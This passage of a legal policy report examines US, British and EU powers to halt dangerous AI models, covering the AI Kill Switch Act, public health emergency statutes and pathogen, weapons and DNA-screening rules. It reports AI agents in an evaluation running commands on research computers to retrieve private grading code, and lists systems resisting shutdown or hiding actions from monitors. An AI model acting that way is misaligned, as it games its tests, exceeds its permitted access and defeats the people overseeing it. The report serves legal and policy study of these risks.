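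OpenAI may have had an incident of its own to report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that five agents ran commands on the company's research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code. A regulator could treat this as a compromise of OpenAI's systems. But whether OpenAI had to report it would again depend on how badly it affected the company's services, and the computers were for research.

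OpenAI could stop the agents itself, so the lack of a legal order may have made little difference. The lack of one would matter a great deal if a developer refused to intervene, did not notice the problem or had lost the ability to stop it. US officials would then have to rely on criminal law. Courts have issued search warrants that let the FBI remove malware from other people's computers, and such warrants would help with agents that had spread to bystanders' machines. Prosecuting anyone would be harder, because the main US hacking law requires intentional access.

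California filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A judgment against OpenAI might make developers more careful, but it would come long after the agents had stopped.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to the break-in with a bill. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also cites the June order against Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The sponsors want the federal government to have clear authority to shut down rogue models, which they evidently think it lacks now. The agency they chose, CISA, can currently only advise a developer.

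US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a text dated ten days before its introduction, contains all the parts that the older statutes lack:

| Part | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred |
| Thing covered | AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Person bound | Companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
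| Measure allowed | Proportionate action, such as suspending accounts, ending user access or shutting the system down |
| Duration and review | No fixed end; the company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |

The Homeland Security Secretary would give the order through CISA's director, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply while it appealed, and its appeal would be considered denied if the secretary did not respond within five days. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records so that investigators could work out what happened. CISA would then check that the company had complied, and the secretary would report to Congress.

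Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. They would have to keep the technical ability to carry out a shutdown, which addresses PauseAI UK's complaint about the British bill. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days. CIRCIA's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but under this proposal the report would come from the developer.

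The definition of a covered incident includes conduct that the developer did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. It also includes incidents that harm nobody, such as a system resisting a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Officials could therefore act on an early warning. But the definition might cover far too many incidents, because an ordinary coding agent that changed a safety setting without permission would seem to meet it. Only the requirement of proportionate action would stop the secretary from shutting down a popular model over a trivial fault.

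In another way the definition is too strict, because the incident must already have occurred. The bill mentions credible risk only in the part about what companies must be technically able to do, although Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". If testers found that a model could design a pandemic virus, but no incident had yet occurred, the secretary could not order anything.

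The bill might not cover the break-in that inspired it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation. The government would have the better argument, since red-teaming under the bill takes place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs when they attacked a real company. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a developer facing $20 million a day would raise the point. Congress could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone outside the test.

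Models that a developer uses only in-house are a bigger gap, because the bill binds companies that make the technology available to others. The revenue threshold could create another gap. If "such technology" means one particular model, a model released this year would have no revenue from last year, so its developer would be exempt during the months when the model's behaviour is least understood. The secretary could update these definitions by rule every year, but a court might reject a rule that dropped the requirement to serve outside customers, since Congress would have written that requirement into the statute.

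US Congress records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. It appears to be still in committee.

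## Public health emergency powers

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could order a shutdown only after an incident. Public health officials can often act sooner. They can quarantine a traveller who has no symptoms, and many health statutes let them rely on their own judgement of the danger. Health law therefore appeals to people who want governments to act on AI before a disaster. But legislators wrote these statutes for germs, poisons and hospitals, and hardly any give officials power over a software company.

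### The argument from public health

The case for using health powers on AI has four steps:

1. AI could kill or injure very large numbers of people.
2. Preventing harm on that scale is better than treating it afterwards.
3. Health law lets officials act against a serious danger before they have proof.
4. So officials should be able to use health powers against dangerous AI.

Doctors have argued for the first two steps for several years. In May 2023, a group of physicians and public health experts called for a moratorium on developing self-improving artificial general intelligence, according to *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) covers loss of control and misuse, such as engineered pathogens and attacks on hospital records. Armitage wants health workers to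 describe these dangers explicitly as threats to health, and to form a coalition like the physicians' movement against nuclear war that won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize.

Others in the field question how likely the worst outcomes are. In *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, Varma (2026), an epidemiologist who has led outbreak responses on three continents, considers the current chance of extinction low but not zero. Varma still worries most about animal viruses as the source of the next pandemic, and sees suicide and mental illness as the more immediate danger from AI. *Public Health Legal Protections in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* calls doomsday scenarios "debatable" but still recommends robust protections. These doubts do little to weaken the argument, since public health routinely deals with small chances of mass death.

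The third step is true, but it does not support the fourth. Health law lets officials act before they know how severe a danger is, but only if it is a type of danger the law covers. They can impose quarantine for a new virus before they know whether it kills one patient in ten or one in a thousand, because everyone agrees that the law covers viruses. An AI model could be far more dangerous than most viruses and still fall outside the statute.

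Public health researchers have mostly applied their field's methods, rather than its legal powers, to AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts disease surveillance methods, which assume that reports are noisy and incomplete, to track AI incidents. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes studying AI as an exposure, like other environmental and behavioural exposures, but accepts that the analogy will not always hold. James Hodge and other public health lawyers discussed catastrophic AI risk for Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute in 2023 and looked to new AI rules and international agreements for a remedy, which seems right given the existing statutes.

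### What a US health emergency declaration does

Under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) can determine that "a disease or disorder" presents a public health emergency, or that one "otherwise exists", for example because of a bioterrorist attack. The secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours. The declaration lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for as long as the emergency continues.

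This trigger is easy to meet. HHS (2026) declared emergencies in Florida and Alabama in October because of Hurricane Isaias. ASPR, the HHS office that prepares for emergencies, lists others for wildfires in Washington State, typhoons in Guam and earthquakes in Puerto Rico. If AI agents cut off power to hospitals, the secretary could declare an emergency the same day, whether or not a person had planned the attack.

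A declaration lets the secretary take "such action as may be appropriate" in response, according to the U.S. Code's *Public health emergencies*. The clause lists grants, awards, contracts and investigations, none of which lets the secretary give orders to a private company, such as telling a developer to switch off a model. HHS does not claim such a power. ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* describes the permitted action as "consistent with other authorities", so the secretary would need another law to authorize an order.

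A US public health emergency declaration mainly frees money and waives rules. HHS can draw on emergency funds, if Congress has put money in them, and hire temporary staff without the usual competition. It can also make it easier for doctors to prescribe controlled drugs by video. If the president has also declared an emergency or disaster, HHS can relax some of the conditions hospitals must meet to be paid under Medicare.

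The opioid crisis shows how a public health emergency declaration works when no infection is involved. HHS declared the emergency on 26 October 2017 and renewed it again in June 2026. According to ASPR, it is the longest-running public health emergency in US history. The Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS* reports that HHS has used the declaration to collect information, speed up trial projects in addiction treatment and support research. The government restricts opioid sales under drug laws that existed before the declaration, and there is no comparable law on AI models for a declaration to support.

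Section 319 could help a little with gathering information. Federal agencies normally need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act before they ask ten or more people the same questions. The secretary can waive this requirement for voluntary surveys during an emergency, or when a new threat is significantly likely to become one. HHS could therefore quickly ask AI companies what their models can do in biology, but the companies could decline to answer.

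A declaration under the PREP Act of 2005 would give officials no means of restraining a model that helped an attacker, although its trigger looks even more useful because the secretary can act on a "credible risk" of a future public health emergency. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As* explains that the declaration shields those who develop, make, distribute or use countermeasures, such as vaccines, from claims for loss, except in cases of wilful misconduct. A company whose AI diagnostic device qualified as a countermeasure might benefit from this protection.

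### The eviction ban

Section 361 of the same act does let officials give orders to the public. It authorises regulations they judge necessary to prevent communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. A second sentence lets them provide for inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected or contaminated animals and articles, "and other measures". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exercises the power. Before the pandemic, officials had used it mainly to quarantine people and to stop the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

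In 2020 the CDC used section 361 to stop landlords from evicting tenants. Congress had passed a 120-day ban that March for homes with federal support, and let it expire in July. The CDC then imposed its own ban, which covered all residential property nationwide and carried penalties for landlords of up to $250,000 in fines and a year in jail. The CDC reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to other states, and that some of those would carry the virus. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, for a month, and the CDC extended it three more times.

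Associations of estate agents and property managers sued. A federal judge in Washington ruled for them in May 2021 but suspended the judgment while the government appealed, and in June the Supreme Court left that suspension in place. Justice Kavanaugh thought the ban unlawful but voted not to intervene because it was due to end in a few weeks. The ban expired on 31 July. Three days later the CDC reimposed it in counties with high transmission, and the associations went back to court.

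In *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's COVID-19 eviction ban by six votes to three in an unsigned opinion.

The majority first relied on the text of section 361. The government argued that the opening sentence let the CDC take any measure it thought necessary to control the spread of disease, but the majority answered that the list of examples shows what kind of measure Congress had in mind. Fumigation and disinfection act on the disease itself, while an eviction ban affects it only indirectly, by preventing evictions that might lead infected tenants to move to another state.

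The majority then applied the major questions doctrine. It noted that between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction, that Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental assistance, and that landlord and tenant law belongs mainly to the states. No earlier regulation under section 361 had come close in scale, and the majority called the section "a wafer-thin reed on which to rest such sweeping power". The justices also asked whether, if the government's reading let the CDC do whatever it judged necessary, the agency could require free grocery delivery for the sick or free computers for people working from home.

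Justice Breyer's dissent, which Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined, offers a respectable alternative reading. Breyer read the opening sentence as granting the power and the list as adding to it, and cited a drafter of the 1944 act who had described the list that way. Health departments had restricted evictions during the 1920 influenza outbreak. The act also plainly allows quarantine, which arguably intrudes more on a person's liberty than an eviction ban does on a landlord's property. Congress had also extended the CDC's ban without objecting to its legal basis.

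The case decided only whether the ban should stay in force during the appeal. Larkin, in *The Sturm und Drang of the CDC’s Home Eviction Moratorium*, describes the decision as interim relief but notes that the majority went out of its way to belittle the government's position. Its interim status limits its formal authority, but the Court relied on it in 2022, in the case about power stations and coal, and a lower court would be very unlikely to ignore it.

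The ruling rejects the reading of section 361 that AI safety advocates would need, under which officials could prevent anything that might lead to disease. That reading would easily support an order against a model that can help design pathogens. Under the majority's reading, the order would have to act on a disease. A model can cause an outbreak only if somebody asks it for help, gets the materials, succeeds in the laboratory and releases the result. That chain of events is at least as long as the one from an eviction to an infection.

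An order against a single model would largely avoid the major questions doctrine, but the statute's text would still not authorize it. If the danger had nothing to do with biology, such as an attack on a power grid by AI agents, the government would have no basis for arguing that the statute applies, because the order would not be meant to stop a communicable disease.

### Infection and contamination in British law

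The closest British power is Part 2A of the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which covers England and Wales. Parliament added it in 2008, after the SARS outbreak, to replace rules dating largely from the nineteenth century. It applies to "infection or contamination" that presents or could present significant harm to human health. The Act does not list diseases or define either term further. Its drafters wanted to cover all kinds of hazard, including chemicals and radiation.

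"Contamination" is the slightly more promising word for AI. People speak of infected computers and contaminated data, but a court would give the words their natural meaning in a statute about human health, much as the judges did with "serious" in the Liberty case. A hospital computer taken over by AI agents may endanger patients without contaminating them.

Under Part 2A, a magistrate can order that a particular object be seized, quarantined, disinfected or destroyed, or that a building be closed. The magistrate must be satisfied that the object or building is or may be infected or contaminated, and that it could infect or contaminate people. This test covers a vial of virus but not a server that holds the virus's design.

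Ministers can also make regulations under section 45C to prevent, control or respond to the incidence or spread of infection or contamination. These can restrict "persons, things or premises" in response to a threat to public health if the minister considers the restriction proportionate. Urgent regulations take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them within 28 days, not counting long recesses. This deadline is looser than the one in the Civil Contingencies Act. Ministers used section 45C to impose the first lockdown in England.

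Simon Dolan, a businessman, challenged that lockdown in court. He and his fellow claimants argued that the Act allowed restrictions on people who might be infected but not on the entire healthy population. Lord Sumption had publicly taken a similar view. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *R (Dolan) v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* in December 2020. It found nothing in section 45C that limited the power to infected people or particular groups, and noted that the section expressly mentions restrictions on events and gatherings. The judges held that Parliament's purpose in 2008 had included giving ministers the means to respond to an epidemic on the scale of COVID-19. The court refused permission to argue the human rights claims, partly because the regulations had since been repealed.

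The Court of Appeal let ministers confine tens of millions of people under a generally worded power, while the US Supreme Court, facing a fairly similar question, would not let the CDC protect tenants from eviction. The outcomes differed partly because section 45C, unlike the US statute, has no list of measures such as fumigation and pest control to narrow it. But the Court of Appeal broadened only the range of people and measures the power covers. The lockdown was aimed at infection, so *Dolan* offers no support for using the Act against a danger that involves neither infection nor contamination.

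### EU threats of unknown origin

Regulation 2022/2371 covers serious cross-border threats to health whose origin is biological, chemical, environmental or "unknown". The threat must be life-threatening or otherwise serious, spread or risk spreading across the borders of member states, and be one that may need coordination by the EU.

The "unknown origin" category, which is broader than anything in the American or British statutes, lets doctors raise an alarm about a cluster of strange illnesses before a laboratory has found the cause. Someone could try to fit AI into it, but it would no longer apply once investigators knew that an AI system was responsible. If the system had been used to make a virus or a poison, the biological or chemical category would apply instead. If it had caused harm in some other way, lawyers might try "environmental", but the regulation's example of an environmental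 origin is the climate.

Meeting the definition has mild consequences for a developer. National authorities must send an alert through the EU's early warning system within 24 hours of becoming aware of a threat that meets the alert criteria. Governments then coordinate in a committee, EU agencies assess the risk, and the Commission can recommend non-binding common measures. The Commission can also formally recognise a public health emergency at EU level, which triggers rules on medicine shortages and lets the EU send experts.

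If the Commission has recognised a public health emergency, the Council can activate Regulation 2022/2372, which it adopted under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. The Commission can then monitor the supply of vaccines, medicines and protective equipment, buy them for member states and help to expand production. The regulation gives no power to stop a company from offering a product.

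The EU could not easily have gone further, because Article 168(5) of the treaty lets it adopt measures against cross-border health threats, "excluding any harmonisation" of national laws. An EU-wide duty to take a model offline for health reasons would probably count as harmonisation, so lawmakers would have to base it on another power, such as the EU's power over the internal market.

Member states therefore retain control over compulsory health measures, and their laws differ. Germany's main statute concerns infections. The French health minister can act on any "serious health threat", of which an epidemic is only one example. However, the measures available mostly concern quarantine and the running of the health system.

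### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty, have the broadest definition of disease. It covers an illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that presents or could present significant harm to humans. Radiation sickness after a reactor accident counts, and a mental illness caused by a chatbot might too.

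The International Health Regulations bind governments, not companies. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency must put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease. The WHO's director-general can then recommend measures, which governments may decline to follow. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", which applies only to communicable diseases.

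Britain and all EU member states are parties to the International Health Regulations, but the EU itself is not. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the regulations in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. It is unclear whether the older version still binds it. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, may therefore have no duty to tell the WHO about an outbreak that began with one of their models.

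### An outbreak traced to AI-assisted design

Suppose hospitals in several countries report a severe new strain of influenza. Investigators find that a man modified it in a rented laboratory with the help of a hosted AI model, and that the model still answers the same questions for other users.

Health authorities could do a great deal to limit the harm from an outbreak, whether the person who caused it had used AI or learned everything from textbooks. In the US, the CDC could quarantine travellers and have contaminated material destroyed. HHS could release medicines from the national stockpile without an emergency declaration, and a separate declaration would let regulators authorise unapproved vaccines. British ministers could close schools or restrict gatherings, and the EU could arrange joint vaccine purchases.

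Acting on the model is much harder, but it matters because someone else could use the model to make a second strain while doctors are still treating the first.

| Power | Could officials get the developer's records? | Could they restrict the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 319 (US) | Only if the developer agrees | No |
| Section 361 (US) | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Section 45C (England and Wales) | Probably, for this outbreak | Perhaps, for questions about this pathogen |
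| Regulation 2022/2371 (EU) | No | No; the Commission could only recommend it |

The CDC's best argument would be that cutting off a model's instructions for a strain already in circulation helps stop its spread. Even this is weak, since people would be catching the virus from each other, not from the model. American officials would do better to get the developer's records with a criminal search warrant. They could also try to restrict foreign access under export law.

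Section 45C gives a British minister a more realistic chance of restricting an AI model. It covers preventing the "incidence" of infection, so the minister would only have to show that a restriction would help prevent new infections, not that the model is making the existing outbreak worse. Regulations could require a developer to make the model refuse questions about modifying influenza, and to hand over records of earlier conversations on the subject. Ministers made a similar demand for information during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they required pubs to keep their customers' contact details. A court might well accept such regulations as a proportionate response to a real outbreak.

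The developer would reply that Parliament was thinking of contact between people, and that the link between a model and an infection depends on a criminal's free choice. These are good points, and they get stronger the further the order goes beyond the outbreak. An order to withdraw the whole model, even from accountants and programmers, would probably be disproportionate if the developer could block the dangerous questions instead. Like other British powers, section 45C would also do little about foreign developers or published weights.

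The case for using public health emergency powers would be even weaker before an outbreak. A minister could argue that a model with worrying test results threatened public health, but would be regulating a research tool because of an infection that did not yet exist. Rules on dangerous pathogens and synthetic DNA are a better source of preventive powers, because they apply before anyone falls ill.

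### Psychological harm from chatbots

In another scenario, a popular chatbot draws large numbers of users into delusions or self-harm, and psychiatric wards fill up in every large country. The model itself is harming people directly, so there is no germ to contain. Varma notes that several lawsuits already allege that conversations with chatbots led people to kill themselves. Nothing so far has approached the scale of this scenario.

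If a chatbot were harming users' mental health, the US secretary of health could declare an emergency on an ordinary reading of section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which covers a "disorder" as well as a disease. The opioid declaration is a close precedent. Emergency funds could pay for crisis lines and extra psychiatric staff. HHS can also study the causes of mental illness under section 301 without a declaration. But the chatbot would stay online unless the developer withdrew it or officials used another law to remove it.

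Section 361 would not help, because the CDC's regulations define a communicable disease as an illness due to an infectious agent or its toxic products. Delusions can spread between people only in the looser sense that commentators call "social contagion". Part 2A of the British Act fails for much the same reason. In the EU, doctors might raise an alert while the cause of the illnesses was unknown, but once it was known they would have to explain how a chatbot fitted any of the remaining categories. The wide definition in the International Health Regulations would be easier to meet, but it is doubtful that a disease would have spread internationally, because each user would have fallen ill from using the product.

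California passed a new law to regulate the chatbots themselves, Senate Bill 243, in 2025. It requires operators of companion chatbots to make clear that users are talking to an AI, have procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts, and give known minors regular reminders. People can sue over violations. Varma calls the law an important milestone but doubts it will be enough, because users may become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is not human.

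American states also have broader emergency health powers than the federal government, and a governor might try to use them. In September 2023, Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham of New Mexico declared gun violence a public health emergency, and the state's health department banned carrying guns in public in and around Albuquerque for 30 days. A federal judge blocked the ban within a week because it probably violated the right to bear arms, and the governor narrowed it to parks and playgrounds. A governor who suspended a chatbot on the same grounds would probably face a free speech challenge just as quickly.

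## Controls on pathogens and other weapons materials

Laws on biological weapons and dangerous pathogens apply as soon as someone tries to obtain the material, and some carry life sentences. Nearly all of them regulate physical things, such as a vial of virus or a strand of DNA, rather than the text an AI model produces. They may still stop an attack designed with a model's help, because the attacker has to turn the design into a physical weapon.

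### The US Select Agent Program

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress told the health and agriculture departments to list the germs and toxins that pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The list has several dozen entries, including Ebola virus and ricin. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Knowingly possessing one without registering is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the person means no harm.

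The rules also cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A laboratory can therefore break the law by holding such DNA, even if it has not made the virus. But a sequence in a text file is not DNA or RNA, so the rules do not cover a model's answers or its weights. Officials could list a new virus that a model had designed but not the model itself, because the statute covers only microorganisms, infectious substances, their components and toxins.

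These statutes are an imperfect fit even for the DNA synthesis industry. In its advice on screening, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) asked Congress to provide clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis under these statutes or a similar law.

### What a weapons offence requires of a developer

The main US offence, 18 U.S.C. 175, punishes anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life in prison. A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers possession that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. A delivery system must be specifically designed to spread an agent, so a general-purpose AI model does not count as one.

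The developer of such a model does not intend it to be used for a weapon, so it does not commit the main offence when a stranger misuses the model. If a group trained a model to design a virus for an attack, prosecutors could charge the group with attempt or conspiracy before it had bought any DNA. Section 177 also lets the government seek an injunction against preparations for the offence, so a judge could order the group to stop running its model. The section does not cover a developer that is only careless.

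Another federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to distribute instructions for a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that somebody use them in a violent federal crime, or to a person the distributor knows intends to use them that way. A model's answer could easily count as instructions. Proving what the developer knew would be harder, since a company with millions of users does not know what most of them are planning. The case would be much stronger if its staff had read a user's plan for an attack and left the account open. It is unclear whether an automated warning that nobody read would count as knowledge.

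Judges may also read a weapons statute more narrowly than it is written. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the chemical weapons statute against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's car, mailbox and door knob. The statute's definition literally covered the chemicals, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover such a crime.

The UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans the development, production and possession of biological agents "of a type and in a quantity" that has no peaceful justification. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Since 2001, the Act has also banned transferring an agent if the supplier knows or "has reason to know" that it is likely to be put to hostile use. This offence could apply to a careless DNA supplier, but not to an AI developer, because a developer transfers no agent.

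Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 looks more threatening to a developer, but a commercial AI company would rarely find it difficult to raise a defence. The section makes it an offence to provide instruction in making biological weapons, including by making the instruction generally available, and prosecutors do not have to start by proving a terrorist purpose. However, a defendant can argue that it acted wholly for a non-terrorist purpose, and once it produces evidence of this, prosecutors must disprove it.

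EU countries have each passed their own laws under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. A 2017 EU directive also requires them to criminalise work on biological weapons for terrorist purposes, and providing weapons instruction to someone while knowing that they intend terrorism. Germany's War Weapons Control Act goes further, with up to three years in prison for anyone who furthers the development of a biological weapon through gross negligence. An executive who released a model after alarming test results might risk prosecution under this provision if the model then helped somebody make such a weapon. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the provision in a case involving AI.

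### Pathogen rules in Britain and the EU

Part 7 of the UK's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires people to notify the Home Office before they keep or use the pathogens and toxins listed in Schedule 5. According to the *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024), the schedule includes synthetic DNA that can encode an infectious form of a listed microbe, as well as any sequence from such a microbe that makes another organism more dangerous. Someone who prints such DNA on a benchtop machine must notify the Home Office first. The maximum sentence for an offence is five years.

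Ministers can order a laboratory to improve its security, exclude a particular person or dispose of the material. A government might want to give an AI developer similar orders, but these powers apply only to substances. Ministers can add only pathogens and toxins to the schedule, so they could not use this power to list model weights.

Other rules close some of the gaps in laboratory controls. DSIT notes that British law requires a licence to possess certain animal pathogens, including DNA that could produce them. British rules on genetic modification treat a full-length, infectious viral genome as a microorganism, but not other loose DNA. EU law requires laboratories to notify national authorities of work with genetically modified microbes, and sets stricter controls on riskier work. France requires authorisation to hold listed microbes and toxins.

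### Who has to screen DNA orders?

Most biologists who need a long piece of DNA send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Screening an order means checking who the customer is and whether the sequence matches a "sequence of concern", one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

The US government first issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). President Biden's 2023 AI order led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to publish its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which required federally funded life sciences researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps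 in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will be fully in force in October 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

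- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify customers and send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through screening software that the standards agency NIST has checked.
- They must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that the screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

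A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that under the 2024 framework, suppliers had mainly vouched for their own compliance.

The policy is an improvement, but it still applies only to people who take federal money. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of a story in *Science*, includes other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many short fragments from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that DNA can be modified without synthesising it from scratch. NIST also has a lot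 to do quickly and no guarantee of funding.

Only Congress can easily extend the screening duty to everyone. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking the White House science office what further statutory authority it needed. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had signed an open letter for mandatory screening that month, alongside American DNA manufacturers. The proposal is sound because a check on DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, though AI companies have an obvious interest in putting the legal duty on another industry. Bipartisan bills are pending in both chambers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term.

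British screening is voluntary. The 2024 guidance recommends that suppliers check customers and orders of at least 50 nucleotides, and report suspicious ones to the police. It also says that a supplier "must" ask for proof that the customer has notified the Home Office about Schedule 5 material, but the Act requires only that the customer notify, not that the supplier ask for proof. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, August 2026) reported that ministers might amend existing law to require screening or introduce new biological weapons legislation. They were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large genetic datasets.

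RAND likewise finds that the law does not require screening across the European Economic Area, where only some suppliers screen. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) lists its screening provisions as a sign of international progress. The provisions will not be binding until the European Parliament and the Council adopt them.

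| Jurisdiction | Duties that bind by law | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| US | Register before holding or transferring listed agents, including some DNA | Condition of federal funding; otherwise voluntary |
| UK | Notify the Home Office before keeping or using listed material, including some DNA | Voluntary |
| EU | National pathogen laws; controls on genetically modified microbes | Voluntary unless the Biotech Act passes |

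*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that making screening a condition of access to the US market may spread it further among suppliers abroad than diplomacy would.

### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act takes a very different approach from the pathogen laws. It defines "restricted data" as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified. The definition does not mention who worked out the data or how. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

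In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after other people published similar material, so no appeal court decided whether the law was valid. In 2001 the Department of Energy used the act to classify a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

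A model that worked out an undisclosed bomb design would produce restricted data under the act's wording, as Morland allegedly did. It is less clear whether the model's weights would count too. They might "incorporate" the data if the model reliably gave the same design, but a general ability to reason about physics is not data concerning a weapon.

The offence also requires that the person communicating the data intends to injure the US or help a foreign nation, or has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in that way. A chatbot's developer would normally have neither at first, but the Department of Energy could change that by writing to warn it that the model was revealing a weapon design. If the company then kept serving foreign users, it would struggle to deny that it had reason to believe. The government can also seek an injunction before a violation happens, so it might be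 able to delay the release of such a model.

A developer has no access to the nuclear secrets it is supposed to avoid revealing, so it cannot easily check whether its model reveals them. To address this, Anthropic voluntarily worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy's weapons agency, on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions.

British law has a narrower rule about information. The 2001 Act lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment, whoever holds the information.

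Biology has no equivalent of restricted data, mainly for historical reasons. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, most knowledge of atomic weapons had come from one secret wartime project. Biology developed in universities and hospitals that publish their results, and vaccine makers need much of the same knowledge as an attacker. The ordinary US classification system covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. In 2011, when federal advisers wanted two journals to omit details of bird flu research by Ron Fouchier and another team, they could only ask. They largely changed their minds a few months later.

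Secrecy is arguably more important for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. A bomb designer still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are extremely hard to get, whereas synthetic DNA is cheap, so lack of knowledge is a larger part of what prevents a biological attack. But a law covering "all data concerning" dangerous viruses would criminalise the work of ordinary virologists. A narrower category, such as specific changes that make a listed virus spread more easily, would be more workable, though it would require a new act of Congress and would face a free speech challenge. Congress has so far restricted only the material. It made synthesising smallpox virus a crime and defined the virus partly by its genetic sequence, but the sequence itself has been public since the 1990s.

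### From a prompt to a laboratory

The Star mentions an April 2026 *New York Times* report that chatbots had told scientists how to buy raw genetic material and turn it into weapons. Suppose a man with a rented laboratory and no public funding gets such advice and the sequence of a modified virus from a hosted model.

| Step | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers him | A crime only if the developer knows or shares his intent | An offence, but with a defence for developers that have no terrorist purpose | Usually a crime only if the developer knows; Germany also punishes gross negligence |
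| He orders the DNA | Nobody has to screen the order | He must notify the Home Office if the DNA is on the list | Nobody has to screen the order |
| The supplier makes it | It must register if the DNA can produce a listed virus | It must notify the Home Office if the DNA is on the list | National pathogen rules may apply |
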